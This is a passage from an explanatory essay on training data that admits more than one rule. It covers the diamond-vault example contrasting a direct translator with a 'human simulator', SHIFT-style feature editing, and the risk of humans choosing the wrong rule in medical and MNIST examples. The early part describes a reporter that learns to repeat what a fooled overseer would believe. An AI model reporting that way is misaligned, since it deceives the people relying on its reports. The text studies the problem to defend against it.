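| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator | Label from a person watching |
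|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place, camera working | yes | yes | yes |
| Thief visibly takes the diamond | no | no | no |
| Thief takes the diamond and fakes the video | no | yes | yes |

The first two rows are in the agreement region, so a reporter would have the same loss on them under either rule, or under any mixture of the two, by the earlier argument about gates. The last row would normally decide between the rules, but the person watching would label it incorrectly, so adding that label to the training set would eliminate the direct translator.

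Mistakes in the simple cases have the same effect. If a labeler is sometimes fooled, the human simulator can copy the mistakes and get a lower loss than an honest reporter, so the data are no longer ambiguous but favor the wrong rule.

Christiano and colleagues look for a training method that works even in the worst case, so they count a method as a failure if they can describe a plausible situation where it produces the human simulator. They find counterexamples to the richer datasets and several kinds of regularization they discuss. These counterexamples don't show that ordinary training would usually produce a human simulator, and they say it isn't obvious whether gradient descent would find the human simulator or the intended rule.

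SHIFT addresses part of this problem, and Marks and colleagues mention a similar case, in which an overseer's approval and desirable behavior predict the training labels equally well. Someone who could recognize the features for "what the person would believe" could remove them without any labels from the disagreement region. But these features would probably be much harder to recognize than those for gendered language, and the vault has no balanced test set, like the one for the biographies, to confirm that the edit worked.

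### When a person chooses the wrong rule

Marking features, editing a network and picking from a list all depend on the person's judgment, and people may prefer a rule because it is familiar. On the quadrant data, with new inputs spread evenly, the diagonal mixture is 75 percent accurate, which is also the average accuracy from choosing an axis at random. If a person picks the right axis with probability *q*, the average accuracy is 50 + 50*q* percent, which is better than the mixture only if *q* is above one half. When *q* is 0.9, the average is 95 percent, but in one case out of ten the person picks the wrong axis and the model is wrong about every input on which the rules disagree.

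This could easily happen in medicine. A developer might tell a network to ignore the ink marks on photographs of skin lesions, although the marks may carry extra information. In the pneumonia data, marking asthma as irrelevant would discourage the model from treating it as a sign of low risk. But the "right reasons" penalty can only push asthma's effect towards zero, so a doctor would need another way to teach the model that asthma raises the risk for patients who don't receive intensive care.

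Ross acknowledges that people sometimes don't know the right explanation or can't easily express it as marks on features. For those cases, he proposes training a series of models and letting an expert inspect them. On Decoy MNIST, the second model in the series recovered the usual accuracy without any marks, although some later ones began to use the squares again. The expert would still need a reason to trust the digit over the square.

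The best protection against a confident mistake is to test the model on held-out labeled examples where the candidate rules disagree. If there are only two candidate rules, a model that follows the wrong one will fail on the first such example that is correctly labeled. A model that mixes the two rules evenly would pass three of these examples about one time in eight. Committing to a single rule therefore makes an error easier to discover, as long as reliable labels can be obtained.
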